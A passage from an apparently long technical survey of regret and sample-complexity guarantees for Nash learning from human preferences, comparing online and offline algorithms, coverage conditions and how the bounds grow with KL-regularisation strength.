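min{ηd⁴ log²T / (κC_min), d²√T log T / √(κC_min)}.

Here κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible scores, and 1/κ plays the same role as the factor e^B for Bradley–Terry comparisons. If scores can reach 5, 1/κ is about 150. Other strongly convex penalties change the first bound only through their strong-convexity constant.

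The proof starts from the quadratic gap bound. In this model, the bound depends on the error in Θ when one side of the comparison has features from π̂_t and the other side can have features in any direction. The data contain features from π̂_t on one side but only features from ρ on the other. The coverage assumption ensures that features from ρ are enough to bound the error in every direction, but this adds a factor of 1/C_min. Two standard estimates then each contribute a factor of d² log T, because Θ has about d² entries. One bounds how far the estimated Θ can be from the true Θ, and the other bounds how often the learner can encounter unfamiliar pairs.

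The regret involves the sum of the expected unfamiliarity of each next pair, while the standard estimate adds up the unfamiliarity of the pairs that occurred. The paper shows that the two sums differ by at most a fraction of the expected sum, plus a lower-order term. Moving that fraction to the other side of the inequality bounds the expected sum. This argument avoids the log log T term that Ji and colleagues' earlier analysis of KL-regularised bandits added when handling a similar sum.

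Unlike Wu and colleagues' bound, this one remains useful as η grows, because the second expression does not contain η. Its main weakness is its dependence on d. Even with the best possible C_min, the first expression is of order ηd⁵ log²T. Language models represent text with thousands of features, and for d = 4,096, d⁵ is about 10¹⁸.

When both results apply, OMG's bound grows more slowly with dimension. With the linear link μ(z) = 1/2 + z, the bilinear model has d(d − 1)/2 features per pair, so OMG's bound is of order ηd⁴ log²T. OMG needs no exploration policy, and its bound has no factor of 1/C_min. Lee and colleagues, however, allow penalties other than KL, and their learner does not have to compute a bonus for every pair.

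They argue that the coverage assumption has reasonable practical counterparts, since developers can obtain diverse responses by sampling from several language models or at several temperatures. They also show how to find an approximate exploration policy with an amount of work that does not grow with T, as long as the prompts are diverse enough. However, diverse text does not guarantee a large C_min, because C_min is tiny if the features barely vary in even one direction.

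### Explore first, then commit

Lee and colleagues also analyse explore-then-commit, a cruder algorithm that can have a better guarantee when there are many features. For the first T₀ rounds, the learner draws both responses from ρ. It then estimates Θ once, computes the equilibrium, and plays that policy in every remaining round.

This algorithm takes advantage of preferences with a simple structure. Suppose Θ has rank at most 2r, meaning that r independent cyclic patterns are enough to describe the preferences. The circle of three responses has r = 1. The learner estimates Θ with a penalty that favours low-rank matrices, so the error depends on r and C_min, and only logarithmically on d.

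The length of the exploration phase balances two costs. Each exploration round can add a constant amount to the regret. After T₀ such rounds, the quadratic bound makes the gap of the final policy about ηr/(κ²C_min⁴T₀), up to a logarithm, and the learner incurs this gap in each remaining round. The two costs are equal when T₀ and the total regret are both of order

√(ηrT log d) / (κC_min²).

If the gap were only linear in the estimation error, the same calculation would give regret of order T^(2/3), which is the usual rate for explore-then-commit. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound of that order that does not depend on η.

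After n exploration comparisons, the final policy has a gap of order 1/n, which is a fast rate. The regret is larger, at √T, only because it also counts the poor policies played during exploration. For a developer who pays for comparisons and cares only about the final model, explore-then-commit converges as fast in n as the algorithms with polylogarithmic regret.

The bound also depends on dimension more than it appears to, because 1/C_min² is at least d². The theorem requires T to be at least of order dr log d/(κ²C_min⁴), which is at least d⁵r log d. The bound can still be much smaller than those for greedy sampling. With d = 10, r = 1, η = 1, C_min = 1/10, a million rounds, and κ and other constants set to 1, the explore-then-commit bound is roughly 200,000, while both greedy bounds exceed a million and so guarantee nothing. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee only for much larger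 T, where log²T is far smaller than √T.

### Searching for the most uncertain response

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* avoids both the exponential factor and the coverage assumption. Its two main theorems each cover a different algorithm, and only one gives logarithmic regret.

The basic algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), updates the policy directly from comparisons, without fitting a preference model or solving for an equilibrium. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with no exponential factor in η. However, T counts rounds, and round t uses on the order of t³ comparisons, which adds up to roughly 25 million after 100 rounds. If the gap falls like 1/√T, reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, or on the order of 1/ε⁸ comparisons. The paper does not optimise the number of comparisons.

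The logarithmic bound belongs to Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO). This version does fit a preference model, and it assumes access to a minimax oracle, a procedure that computes the equilibrium of any estimated game exactly. As in Wu and colleagues' theorem, the learner has a list of N candidate preference functions that includes the true one. BENPO's policies satisfy

Gap₂(π₁) + … + Gap₂(π_T) ≤ order of η · E · log(NT),

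where Gap₂(π) = 2 · Gap(π) is the two-sided gap and E is the eluder coefficient of the list. The paper's experiments with language models use a third, lighter algorithm, which neither theorem covers.

BENPO resembles Ye and colleagues' online algorithm, which achieved only the slow rate. But their enhancer is a whole policy, chosen for the uncertainty of the overall win probability, while BENPO searches over individual responses for each prompt.

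The quadratic gap bound suggests why the finer search helps. The gap depends on the squared error for the worst response to each prompt, averaged over prompts. An overall win probability averages the errors before squaring them, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose that, for each prompt, the explorer picks the response whose comparison with π̂_t is most uncertain. That uncertainty limits the error for every other response to the same prompt. The gap in each round is then at most of order η log(NT) times the squared uncertainty of the pair the learner compares next. By the definition of the eluder coefficient, these squared uncertainties add up to about E, which gives a bound of the same order as the theorem's.

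When preferences are linear in k features of a pair, E and log N are both typically of order k log T, so the bound becomes ηk² log²T, the same as OMG's. BENPO therefore extends OMG's rate to general classes of preference functions and to many prompts.

In Lee and colleagues' theorem, described above, η appears only as a linear factor and the difficulty of exploration appears in C_min. The paper is therefore wrong to state that their logarithmic bound still grows exponentially with η. Earlier work did need at least one of linear payoffs, a coverage assumption or an exponential factor. BENPO needs none of them, but it searches over every possible response to a prompt, which is impractical for a language model without approximation.

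All the algorithms with logarithmic regret also need an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* leaves open whether a learner can achieve logarithmic regret with only ordinary optimisation steps.

The table compares the guarantees for a KL penalty, omitting constants and the failure probability.

| Algorithm | Main assumption | Gap counted | Regret bound | Price |
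|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMG (Nayak and colleagues) | Payoffs linear in k features of a pair | Two-sided | min{ηk² log²T, k√T log T} | A bonus for every pair; a single payoff table |
| Greedy sampling against π₀ (Wu and colleagues) | True preferences among N candidates | One-sided | e^η · E · log(NT) as stated; about e^(9η) in the proof | Exponential growth in η |
| Greedy sampling against ρ (Lee and colleagues) | Bilinear preferences; ρ covers all d features | One-sided | min{ηd⁴ log²T/(κC_min), d²√T log T/√(κC_min)} | A known exploration policy; at least d⁵ in the fast bound |
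| Explore-then-commit (Lee and colleagues) | As above, with Θ of rank at most 2r | One-sided | √(ηrT log d)/(κC_min²) | Regret of order √T; a long minimum horizon |
| BENPO (*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*) | True preferences among N candidates | Two-sided, same policy for both players | η · E · log(NT) | A search over all responses to each prompt |

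## How much must an offline dataset cover?

An offline learner receives a fixed set of comparisons. For a single learner that uses pessimism, single-policy coverage is enough, meaning the data need to be informative only about the responses the optimal policy gives. A game requires broader coverage because a policy is an equilibrium only if no reply to it does better than copying it, and the learner can check this only with data on the replies. The usual requirement is therefore unilateral coverage, meaning the dataset must be informative about every pair of policies in which one player keeps its equilibrium policy and the other deviates.

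Under this condition, Zhang and colleagues proved in April 2026 that the gap shrinks like 1/n. Wu and colleagues had proved the same rate in October 2025 under what they call single-policy coverage, a condition that an earlier impossibility result seems to rule out.

### Two games that the same data cannot tell apart

The impossibility result comes from Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* They study zero-sum games without a penalty, and count a pair of actions as covered if it has a positive probability of appearing in the data. They compare three conditions:

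- Single-strategy coverage: the data cover the equilibrium pair.
- Unilateral coverage: the data also cover every pair that arises when one player deviates from the equilibrium.
- Uniform coverage: the data cover every pair of actions.

The counterexample consists of two games whose payoff matrices differ in one entry. Player 1 picks a row to maximise the payoff, and player 2 picks a column to minimise it.

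| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The dataset contains no examples of (a₂, b₁), but any number of examples of the other three pairs. The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2, so the data cover the equilibrium of both games and one of the two unilateral deviations from each. The learner still cannot tell which game it is in, because the games differ only at (a₂, b₁).

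Suppose player 1 plays a₁ with probability p and player 2 plays b₁ with probability q. The two-sided gap is then at least 0.5 − 0.25(p + q) in game 1 and at least 0.25(p + q) in game 2. These bounds sum to 0.5, so any pair of strategies the learner returns has a gap of at least 0.25 in at least one game, however large the dataset.

Since only one deviation was missing, Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough in general. They also prove that unilateral coverage is enough. In a one-step game with K actions per player, their pessimistic algorithm has a gap of order K·√(C/n), where C is the largest ratio between how often a deviation from equilibrium produces an action pair and how often the data contain it. This is the slow rate expected without a penalty.

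### The same obstacle with preferences

Cui and Du's payoff tables are not skew-symmetric, so their example does not directly apply to preference games. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) closes this loophole. It proves that there are two preference functions and a data-collecting policy such that the equilibrium policy of either game never gives a response more than twice as often as the data-collecting policy does, and yet every learner has an average gap of at least 1/8 in one of the games for every n. (This is the two-sided gap with payoffs in [−1, 1] and no penalty.)

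In a small example, the data compare responses A and B, each sampled half the time, and never include C. A and B tie in both of two possible games. In game 1, C loses to A 75% of the time but always beats B, so always answering A is an equilibrium policy. In game 2, A and B swap roles, so always answering B is an equilibrium policy.

If the learner gives C with probability r, an opponent who always gives C gains (1 − r)/8 on average over the two games. An opponent who always gives the response that beats C gains r/4. For any r, at least one of these gains is 1/12 or more, so the learner has a one-sided gap of at least 1/12 in one of the games. The learner has full information about A and B, but the right mixture of them depends on how each does against C.

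These are worst-case results, and a dataset can safely omit a deviation that would have been a bad move. If C lost to both A and B, the learner would not need data on C. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses this observation to prove a guarantee for a self-play algorithm that trains with a χ² penalty, although the gap is measured without one. The gap is small if, for every policy, the data cover some reply that is close to the best one, but the rate is slow.

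### A fast rate without pessimism

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is the offline form of greedy sampling, with payoffs fitted by least squares. It does without the pessimism on which Ye and colleagues' offline algorithm and Cui and Du's both rely. (A self-play version replaces the exact equilibrium with gradual updates.)

Their theorem measures coverage with the same kind of ratio as the single-learner D², now for pairs of responses. D²(a, b) is the largest ratio, over any two candidate preference functions, of their squared difference on the pair to their average squared difference on the data. The unilateral coverage constant is

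C = the largest average of D²(a, b), over all policies π, when a comes from π and b comes from π⋆.

For general zero-sum games, the definition also includes the case where the players swap roles. If the learner has N candidates and one is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap of the returned policies ≤ order of (η + η³) · C · log(N/δ)/n.

For N = 1,000, C = 5, δ = 0.05 and η = 1, the constants in Zhang and colleagues' proof give a one-sided gap of at most 0.01 after about 250,000 comparisons, and at most 0.001 after about 2.5 million. Ye and colleagues' slow-rate bound requires about 16 million and 1.6 billion comparisons for the same gaps, although it defines C a little differently. The advantage depends on η: at η = 10, Zhang and colleagues' bound requires about 140 million comparisons for a gap of 0.01, more than the slow-rate bound does.

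### The estimated equilibrium stays close to the true one

The quadratic bound limits the gap to at most ηe²/2, where e is the learner's worst error in estimating how often any single response beats π̂. This does not immediately help an offline learner, because π̂ depends on the data and nobody can say in advance whether a dataset will be informative about it. A coverage condition therefore has to refer to a fixed policy such as π⋆.

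Zhang and colleagues make the switch with a stability lemma, which bounds the distance between the two equilibria. In a preference game, both players use the same policy, and the proof is short. As before, M is the table of true preference margins, M̂ is the estimate, and Δ = M̂ − M. Let s = ‖π̂ − π⋆‖₁ be the distance between the equilibria, and let e⋆ be the largest absolute entry of Δπ⋆, the learner's worst error in estimating how often a single response beats π⋆.

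1. By the equilibrium formula, log π⋆(a) equals log π₀(a) + η(Mπ⋆)(a) plus a constant. The same holds for π̂ with M̂. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π̂(a) − π⋆(a), and add up over all responses. The constants disappear because both policies sum to 1, which leaves KL(π̂‖π⋆) + KL(π⋆‖π̂) = η(π̂ − π⋆)ᵀ(M̂π̂ − Mπ⋆).
2. The last factor equals M̂(π̂ − π⋆) + Δπ⋆. By skew-symmetry, (π̂ − π⋆)ᵀM̂(π̂ − π⋆) = 0. The right-hand side is therefore η(π̂ − π⋆)ᵀΔπ⋆, which is at most η·s·e⋆.
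3. Each KL divergence on the left is at least s²/2, by Pinsker's inequality. Hence s² ≤ η·s·e⋆, and so **s ≤ ηe⋆**.

Adding the distances for both players gives 2ηe⋆, which is how Zhang and colleagues state the lemma. They describe step 3 as strong monotonicity, meaning that as two policies move apart, the slopes of their penalties must differ by a proportional amount. Without the penalty there is no such bound, and a tiny error in one win rate can move the equilibrium a long way.

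In the earlier cycle with 70% win rates and one estimate wrong by 0.10, e⋆ is 0.033 at η = 1. The equilibrium can therefore move by at most 0.033 under the lemma, and it actually moves by 0.023.

The rest of the proof replaces e with e⋆. Errors in estimated win rates are never larger than 1, so e ≤ e⋆ + s ≤ (1 + η)e⋆. Substituting this into the quadratic bound gives

Gap(π̂) ≤ η(1 + η)² · e⋆²/2,

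which is where the η³ comes from. Zhang and colleagues reach the same order by a different route, which splits the gap into two parts and bounds each by the squared distance between the equilibria and the squared error.

Finally, e⋆² is at most the average squared error when the worst response plays π⋆. An opponent who gives the worst response to every prompt is one of the deviations in the definition of C, so this average is at most C times the average squared error on the data, which is of order log(N/δ)/n. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states its stability lemma in terms of the largest error over all pairs, but also proves a version that uses these averaged squared errors.

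### Covering the reference policy instead

Wu and colleagues' offline algorithm is nearly the same. It fits the preferences by maximum likelihood instead of least squares and returns the equilibrium of the estimated game. Their theorem guarantees a one-sided gap of at most ε once

n ≥ 8η · (e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) · C₀ · log(N/δ)/ε.

The coverage coefficient C₀ is the largest value of π₀(a)π₀(b)/(μ₁(a)μ₂(b)), where π₀ is the reference policy and μ₁ and μ₂ are the frequencies of responses in the first and second positions of the dataset. Multiplying μ₁ and μ₂ makes sense only if the two responses in each comparison were chosen independently. If both come from π₀, C₀ = 1.

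Wu and colleagues' "single-policy coverage" coefficient, C₀, measures how well the data cover the reference policy π₀ in both seats of the game. It does not involve π⋆, so it differs from the condition its name suggests, which Cui and Du proved insufficient. Under the KL penalty, no equilibrium or best-response policy gives any response more than e^η times as often as π₀ does. Data that cover π₀ against π₀ therefore also cover every regularised best response against π⋆, with a coefficient at most e^(2η) times larger. Because this includes the deviations that a penalised opponent would make, the condition does not conflict with Cui and Du's theorem. Their theorem is also for games without a penalty, where best responses need not stay close to π₀.

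Wu and colleagues' condition also has a practical advantage. A developer who sampled the responses from known models can check it in advance, at least in principle, whereas C depends on an equilibrium that nobody knows yet.

Wu and colleagues claim the first 1/ε sample complexity for offline learning from general preferences. Zhang and colleagues, who do not cite Wu and colleagues, claim the first 1/n rate for offline learning in KL-regularised zero-sum games and the first guarantee without pessimism. A preference game is a KL-regularised zero-sum game, and Wu and colleagues' algorithm also avoids pessimism, so Wu and colleagues have priority for preference games. Zhang and colleagues' contributions are the extension to general payoffs, the use of unilateral coverage, and a bound with no exponential factor in η.

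That last difference is large. The table shows the factor that multiplies the coverage coefficient and log(N/δ)/ε in each bound, for a one-sided gap measured in win probability.

| η | Wu and colleagues, as stated | Wu and colleagues' condition, opponent held fixed | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 30 | 48 |
| 3 | 2 × 10¹³ | 4,800 | 790 |
| 10 | 2 × 10³⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 27,000 |

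The middle column uses the argument that reduced the exponential factor in the online theorem. Here, moving both players to π₀ introduces a factor of e^(2η). The factor in the theorem then becomes 4ηe^(2η), so most of the original factor comes from the proof technique.

Wu and colleagues ask whether the exponential dependence is necessary, and under their condition some of it is. In the two-response example from the online setting, π₀ gives B with probability e^(−η/2) and the learner does not know whether A or B wins. If the data come from π₀, then C₀ = 1, but the first comparison of A with B appears only after about e^(η/2)/2 comparisons, or about 11,000 at η = 20. Zhang and colleagues' bound does not remove this requirement, because C is in the thousands here.

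### Which deviations matter under a penalty?

The two coverage coefficients in the table can be very different. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, always tie, so that π⋆ = π₀. The data are pairs sampled from π₀, which gives A and B about half the time each and C once in a million. Suppose also that the candidates include every possible table of preferences, so that no pair is informative about any other. Then C₀ = 1, but the unilateral coverage constant is one million, because it allows for an opponent who always answers C. At η = 1, no sensible opponent would do that, because the KL penalty would be about 14 and the most anyone can gain from winning is less than 1.

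The data need to cover only regularised best responses, and this holds without an exponential factor. Neither theorem states this, but a small change to the stability proof shows it.

Unrealistic opponents enter the proof in step 2, which bounds (π̂ − π⋆)ᵀΔπ⋆ using the worst error over all responses, including those that neither policy ever gives in practice. A weighted average can replace the worst case. Write v = Δπ⋆ for the list of errors and ℓ(a) = log(π̂(a)/π⋆(a)), and let m(a) = (π̂(a) − π⋆(a))/ℓ(a). This m(a) is called the logarithmic mean of the two probabilities, and it is never larger than their ordinary average. Let X be the sum of the two KL divergences in step 1. Then

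X = η · Σₐ m(a)ℓ(a)v(a) ≤ η · √(Σₐ m(a)ℓ(a)²) · √(Σₐ m(a)v(a)²),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum under the first square root is X itself. The inequality is therefore self-bounding, like the one in the quadratic gap proof, and solving it gives

X ≤ η² · (average of v(a)²),

where a comes from π̂ half the time and from π⋆ the other half. Since s² ≤ X, this also bounds the distance between the equilibria. In the cycle example, it lowers the bound on the distance from 0.033 to 0.027.

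The gap itself is at most η times the average squared error against π̂, for responses from a policy between π̂ and its best response. Changing the opponent from π̂ to π⋆ changes each error by at most s. Putting these together,

Gap(π̂) ≤ 2(η + η³) · C_reg · (average squared error on the data).

The constant C_reg has the same definition as C, except that π ranges only over policies proportional to π₀(a) · exp(η f(a)), with f between 0 and 1. Every equilibrium and every regularised best response has this form. The dependence on η outside the constant is the same as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. In the example with three tied responses, C_reg is about 4.7 at η = 1, compared with one million for C.

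The constant C_reg can still grow exponentially with η if the data come from π₀. In the two-response example, a best response may use B thousands of times as often as π₀ does, and C_reg is then large because the data contain too few examples of B. A dataset with enough examples of B, perhaps from a second model, would have a small C_reg.

### Is unilateral coverage necessary with a penalty?

Zhang and colleagues write that unilateral coverage is necessary for solving offline zero-sum games, and Chen and colleagues call it the minimal condition in the worst case. Both cite Cui and Du for this. Neither paper proves a lower bound for the regularised game, and the derivation above shows that a fast rate is possible even when C is far too large for their theorems to be useful.

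Cui and Du's argument also does not apply directly, because with a KL penalty the equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that π₀ can give. A dataset that never contains some pair of these responses therefore fails to cover the equilibrium itself. If coverage means only that a pair has a positive probability of appearing, then single-strategy, unilateral and uniform coverage are the same condition.

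A missing pair is still harmful. Suppose the players in Cui and Du's two games have uniform reference policies and η = 1, and the learner assigns a payoff of 0.5 to the missing pair. The learner's two-sided gap is then about 0.019 in both games, which is much smaller than 0.25 but does not shrink as the dataset grows.

When every pair has some chance of appearing, the remaining question is which coverage constant determines the number of comparisons needed. The preference example with A, B and C shows how a penalty blurs the distinction between covering the equilibrium and covering deviations from it. Suppose η = 100 and π₀ gives C once in 10,000 responses, otherwise choosing equally between A and B. Without a penalty, game 1 has equilibria that never use C. With the penalty, the equilibrium found numerically uses C about 0.6% of the time, roughly 61 times as often as π₀ does, so data from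 π₀ cover the equilibrium itself poorly.

In one sense, covering the equilibrium alone is enough. Any policy of the exponential form produces each response at most e^(2η) times as often as π⋆ does, so C_reg is at most e^(2η) times the average of D²(a, b) when both responses come from π⋆. With a penalty, single-policy coverage as usually defined therefore gives a fast rate, but the factor e^(2η) becomes infinite as the penalty vanishes. This agrees with Cui and Du's result for games with no penalty.

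Some dependence on how well the data cover π⋆ looks unavoidable. When every preference margin is a difference between two scores, the game splits into two reward problems, and one comparison gives no more information about the scores than two separate ratings would. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for a single offline learner, which grows with the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy, should therefore apply to these games too. The bound does not address whether the data must also cover deviations from the equilibrium, and it is still open whether a learner can succeed with data on the equilibrium alone if the dependence on η must be polynomial.

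## Does the fast rate survive weak regularisation?

The fast rate holds for every finite η, but a weaker penalty (larger η) delays it. The error starts to fall like 1/n only once it is below about 1/η, and from then on the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to η. Several online algorithms achieve this linear growth. The offline bound for games grows like η³, and the bounds for greedy sampling against the reference policy grow exponentially in η. Approximating the equilibrium of the game without penalties requires a larger η as the target error shrinks, which removes the advantage of the fast rate.

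### How the bounds grow with η

The table shows the η-dependent factor in each bound and omits data coverage, dimension and most constants. The payoffs are win probabilities throughout.

| Guarantee | Factor | η = 1 | η = 10 | η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, regret of order √T (Lee and colleagues) | √η | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| OMG (Nayak and colleagues), greedy sampling with an exploration policy (Lee and colleagues), BENPO | η | 1 | 10 | 100 |
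| Offline greedy learning (Zhang and colleagues) | η + 1.25η³ | 2.3 | 1,260 | 1.3 million |
| Greedy sampling against π₀, with the opponent held fixed in the proof | ηe^η | 2.7 | 220,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Greedy sampling against π₀, original proof (Wu and colleagues) | about e^(9η) | 8,100 | 10³⁹ | 7 × 10³⁹⁰ |

The third row starts from the factor 2η + 10η³ in Zhang and colleagues' proof. Their payoffs range over [−1, 1], so their η is half the η used here.

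The theorems leave out a limit on the exponential factors. These factors arise because a policy can give a response at most e^η times as often as π₀ does. That ratio also cannot exceed 1/α, where α is the smallest probability that π₀ gives to any response, so e^η in the fourth row can be replaced by the smaller of e^η and 1/α. If π₀ chooses equally among 20 responses, the factor is at most 20η. This rarely helps with a language model, because a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

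The exponential bound can be tighter when the penalty is strong. Lee and colleagues apply Wu and colleagues' theorem to their bilinear model. Suppose there is one cyclic pattern, the exploration policy is as good as possible, and we ignore the slope of the link function. With the factor from the fourth row, the regret bound then grows like ηe^η · d³, where d is the number of features. The bound for greedy sampling with an exploration policy grows like ηd⁵. The first bound is smaller when η < 2 log d, a threshold of 3.2 for five features and 16.6 for 4,096.

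Chen and colleagues' theorem for offline games with H steps also has η and η³ terms, but it excludes weak penalties altogether. Its condition on η rearranges to

4H² · (η + log(1/α)) ≤ 1.

Even with one step and a tiny η, this condition requires α to be at least 0.78. If the reference policy ever gives positive probability to more than one action, α is at most 1/2 and the condition fails. If the reference policy is always deterministic, the penalty forces every policy to match it, so there is nothing to learn. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover any game where there is something to learn, although a better proof might remove the condition.

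### Placing training runs on this scale

If a developer multiplies the KL divergence by a coefficient and uses the win probability as the payoff, η is one divided by that coefficient. Coefficients of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 therefore give η = 1, 10 and 100, the three columns of the table. If payoffs range over [−1, 1], the same coefficients correspond to η = 2, 20 and 200. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning, which has no fixed range, the coefficient alone does not give a comparable value of η.

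A trained model's behaviour also gives information about η. Let w be the probability that the equilibrium policy π⋆ beats the reference policy. Taking logarithms in the equilibrium formula, averaging under each policy and subtracting gives

KL(π⋆‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π⋆) = η(w − 1/2).

A model with a divergence of 10 from its reference policy and an 80% win rate against it can therefore be an equilibrium only if η is at least 33. Because w is at most 1, the two divergences add up to at most η/2. At η = 1 that limit is 0.5, a very small change for a response hundreds of tokens long. If A always beats B and the reference policy chooses them equally often, the equilibrium policy chooses A 62% of the time at η = 1 and 99% of the time at η = 10.

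Ye and colleagues cite an RLHF experiment in which training made responses more than e²⁵ times as likely, which suggests how large η can be. That experiment used a reward, but a preference-game equilibrium equally far from its reference policy would need η above 25. At η = 25, the linear factor is 25, the cubic factor is about 20,000 and ηe^η is about 2 × 10¹². If training commonly moves models this far, the exponential bounds are too loose to be useful.

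### Where the cubic term comes from

The gap bound, ηe²/2, is quadratic in e, the learner's worst error in estimating win rates against its own policy π̂, but linear in η. The cubic term in η appears when an offline proof replaces e with e⋆, the same error against π⋆, which multiplies the bound by up to (1 + η)². In Zhang and colleagues' version, the gap includes the squared distance between the estimated and true equilibria, multiplied by a factor of η. Their stability lemma contributes another η², for a total factor of 2η + 10η³.

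The cubic growth cannot be avoided if e⋆ is all we know about the error. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The learner wrongly believes that every pair ties, so it plays the reference policy. Each of its estimates is wrong by 0.5, but the errors almost cancel when averaged over π⋆'s responses because π⋆ is nearly uniform.

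| η | Error e⋆ | Gap | Gap divided by e⋆² | Upper bound on that ratio, η(1 + η)²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0054 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 605 |
| 100 | 0.00020 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 510,000 |

Between η = 10 and η = 100 the ratio grows nearly 800-fold, close to the thousandfold growth of η³.

However, informative data would show that such a learner is badly wrong. The coverage constant in Zhang and colleagues' theorem uses the average of the squared errors, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel. Let ξ be the largest root-mean-square error for any one response against draws from π⋆. In the example, ξ is 0.41, which is hundreds of times larger than e⋆ at η = 10.

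Using ξ restores linear growth once the estimates are accurate enough. For a single prompt, the argument has three steps:

1. By the equilibrium formula, the exponents of π̂ and π⋆ differ by at most η(e⋆ + s/2), apart from a constant, where s is the distance between the two policies. The stability lemma for preference games gives s ≤ ηe⋆, and e⋆ ≤ ξ, so the difference is at most η(η + 2)ξ/2.
2. If ξ ≤ 1/(η(η + 2)), this is at most 1/2. After normalising, π̂ gives no response more than 2.72 times as often as π⋆ does.
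3. The average squared error against π̂ is then at most 2.72ξ² for every response. Hence e² ≤ 2.72ξ², and the quadratic bound gives **Gap(π̂) ≤ 1.36ηξ²**.

The learner needs about η⁴ · C · log N comparisons to satisfy the condition in step 2, where C is the coverage constant and N is the number of candidate preference functions. After that, about η · C · (log N)/ε comparisons are enough for accuracy ε. The second number is larger when ε < 1/η³, which is 0.001 at η = 10 and one in a million at η = 100. The cubic term therefore describes a long initial phase, at least when there is one prompt. With many prompts, C controls only the average error, so a few badly estimated prompts could make the cubic term persist beyond this phase.

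### When the fast rate begins

Nayak and colleagues' regret bound for OMG is the smaller of ηk² log²T and k√T log T, where k is the number of features of a response pair. The two are equal when √T = ηk log T, and at that point the bound guarantees an average gap of at most 1/η per round. The table gives the crossover for three responses with unrelated win rates (k = 3), with constants set to 1.

| η | Rounds before the fast bound is smaller | Average gap at that point |
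|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 1 |
| 10 | 124,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 26 million | 0.01 |

A learner at η = 100 that needs an accuracy of only 0.05 gets nothing from the fast bound.

Lee and colleagues looked for this transition in a simulation of their greedy algorithm. They used one prompt, a logistic link and preferences with a single cyclic pattern. One set of runs had 20 responses with d = 5 features, and another had 40 responses with d = 10. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds. They varied η from 0.01 to 10,000 and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

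Regret followed a log T curve at η = 0.01 and a √T curve at η = 1,000. The researchers fitted both curves at each η and compared the fits to find where the change occurred. Regret after 10,000 rounds first rose in proportion to η and then levelled off, as the minimum of the two bounds predicts.

This experiment is an easy test at small η. A learner that never moved from the reference policy would have a gap of at most η/8 per round, so at η = 0.01 its total regret could not exceed 12.5. Regret's initial rise in proportion to η is also weak evidence for the theorem, because any fixed estimation error produces a gap proportional to η when η is small. The levelling-off is more informative. Regret did not grow exponentially even at η = 10,000, which fits the ceiling of 1/α on the exponential factor, here 20 or 40. The simulation used the uniform policy as both the reference and the exploration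 policy, so its sampling rule was the same as Wu and colleagues'.

The theorem puts the crossover for a KL penalty at

η = √(κC_min) · √T / (d² log(T/d)),

where κ is the smallest slope of the link function and C_min measures how well the exploration policy covers the features. With the simulation's settings and the best possible C_min, this is about 0.04 for d = 5 and 0.001 for d = 10. The second value lies below every η in the experiment, though constants that the theorem omits could move both figures a long way. The formula does predict that more features bring the slow regime on at a smaller η.

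Solving the equilibrium equation directly also became unstable at large η, so the researchers raised η in stages and started each calculation from the previous stage's solution.

### The equilibrium without penalties

Some developers may want a policy that no opponent can beat and use the penalty only as a tool for finding it. A policy's gap without penalties is at most its penalised gap plus D/η, where D is the largest possible divergence from the reference policy. To guarantee a gap of ε without penalties, a learner can set η = 2D/ε and reduce the penalised gap to ε/2.

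| Comparisons needed for a penalised gap of ε | Comparisons needed for a gap of ε without penalties |
|---|---|
| order η/ε | order D/ε² |
| order η³/ε | order D³/ε⁴ |
| order e^η/ε | order e^(2D/ε)/ε |

In the first row, the fast rate has turned back into the slow one, and the same happens with regret. If the conversion adds DT/η to OMG's fast bound, the best choice of η gives a total of about 2k√(DT) log T. Nayak and colleagues already guarantee regret of order k√T log T without a penalty, so going through the penalised game doesn't improve the rate.

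The bound in the second row is worse than the slow rate. The longer argument with ξ does not improve that bound, because its initial phase alone takes order 1/ε⁴ comparisons when η is of order 1/ε. Cui and Du's pessimistic algorithm needs order 1/ε² under unilateral coverage. Pessimism therefore gives a better guarantee than a nearly vanishing penalty for learning the unpenalised equilibrium offline.

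A sharper estimate of the bias D/η would not restore the fast rate for cyclic preferences. In the circle of three responses with two-thirds win rates and reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the penalised equilibrium approaches the uniform policy as η grows. Substituting the uniform policy into the equilibrium formula gives a gap without penalties of about 0.37/η. This is smaller than the general bound of 1.6/η but shrinks at the same rate. Reducing the gap to 0.0001 requires η of about 3,700.

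A much smaller η is enough when one response clearly wins. Suppose there are only two responses, A beats B 60% of the time, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The equilibrium gives B with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1η)), where 0.1 is A's winning margin over one half, so its gap in the game without penalties shrinks exponentially in η. An η of about 69 reduces the gap to 0.0001. A learner that knew the margin in advance could choose η of order log(1/ε) and keep the 1/ε rate, up to a logarithmic factor. But an unknown margin may be about 1.3/η, which makes the gap about 0.28/η, so a guarantee for every two-response game still needs η of order 1/ε.

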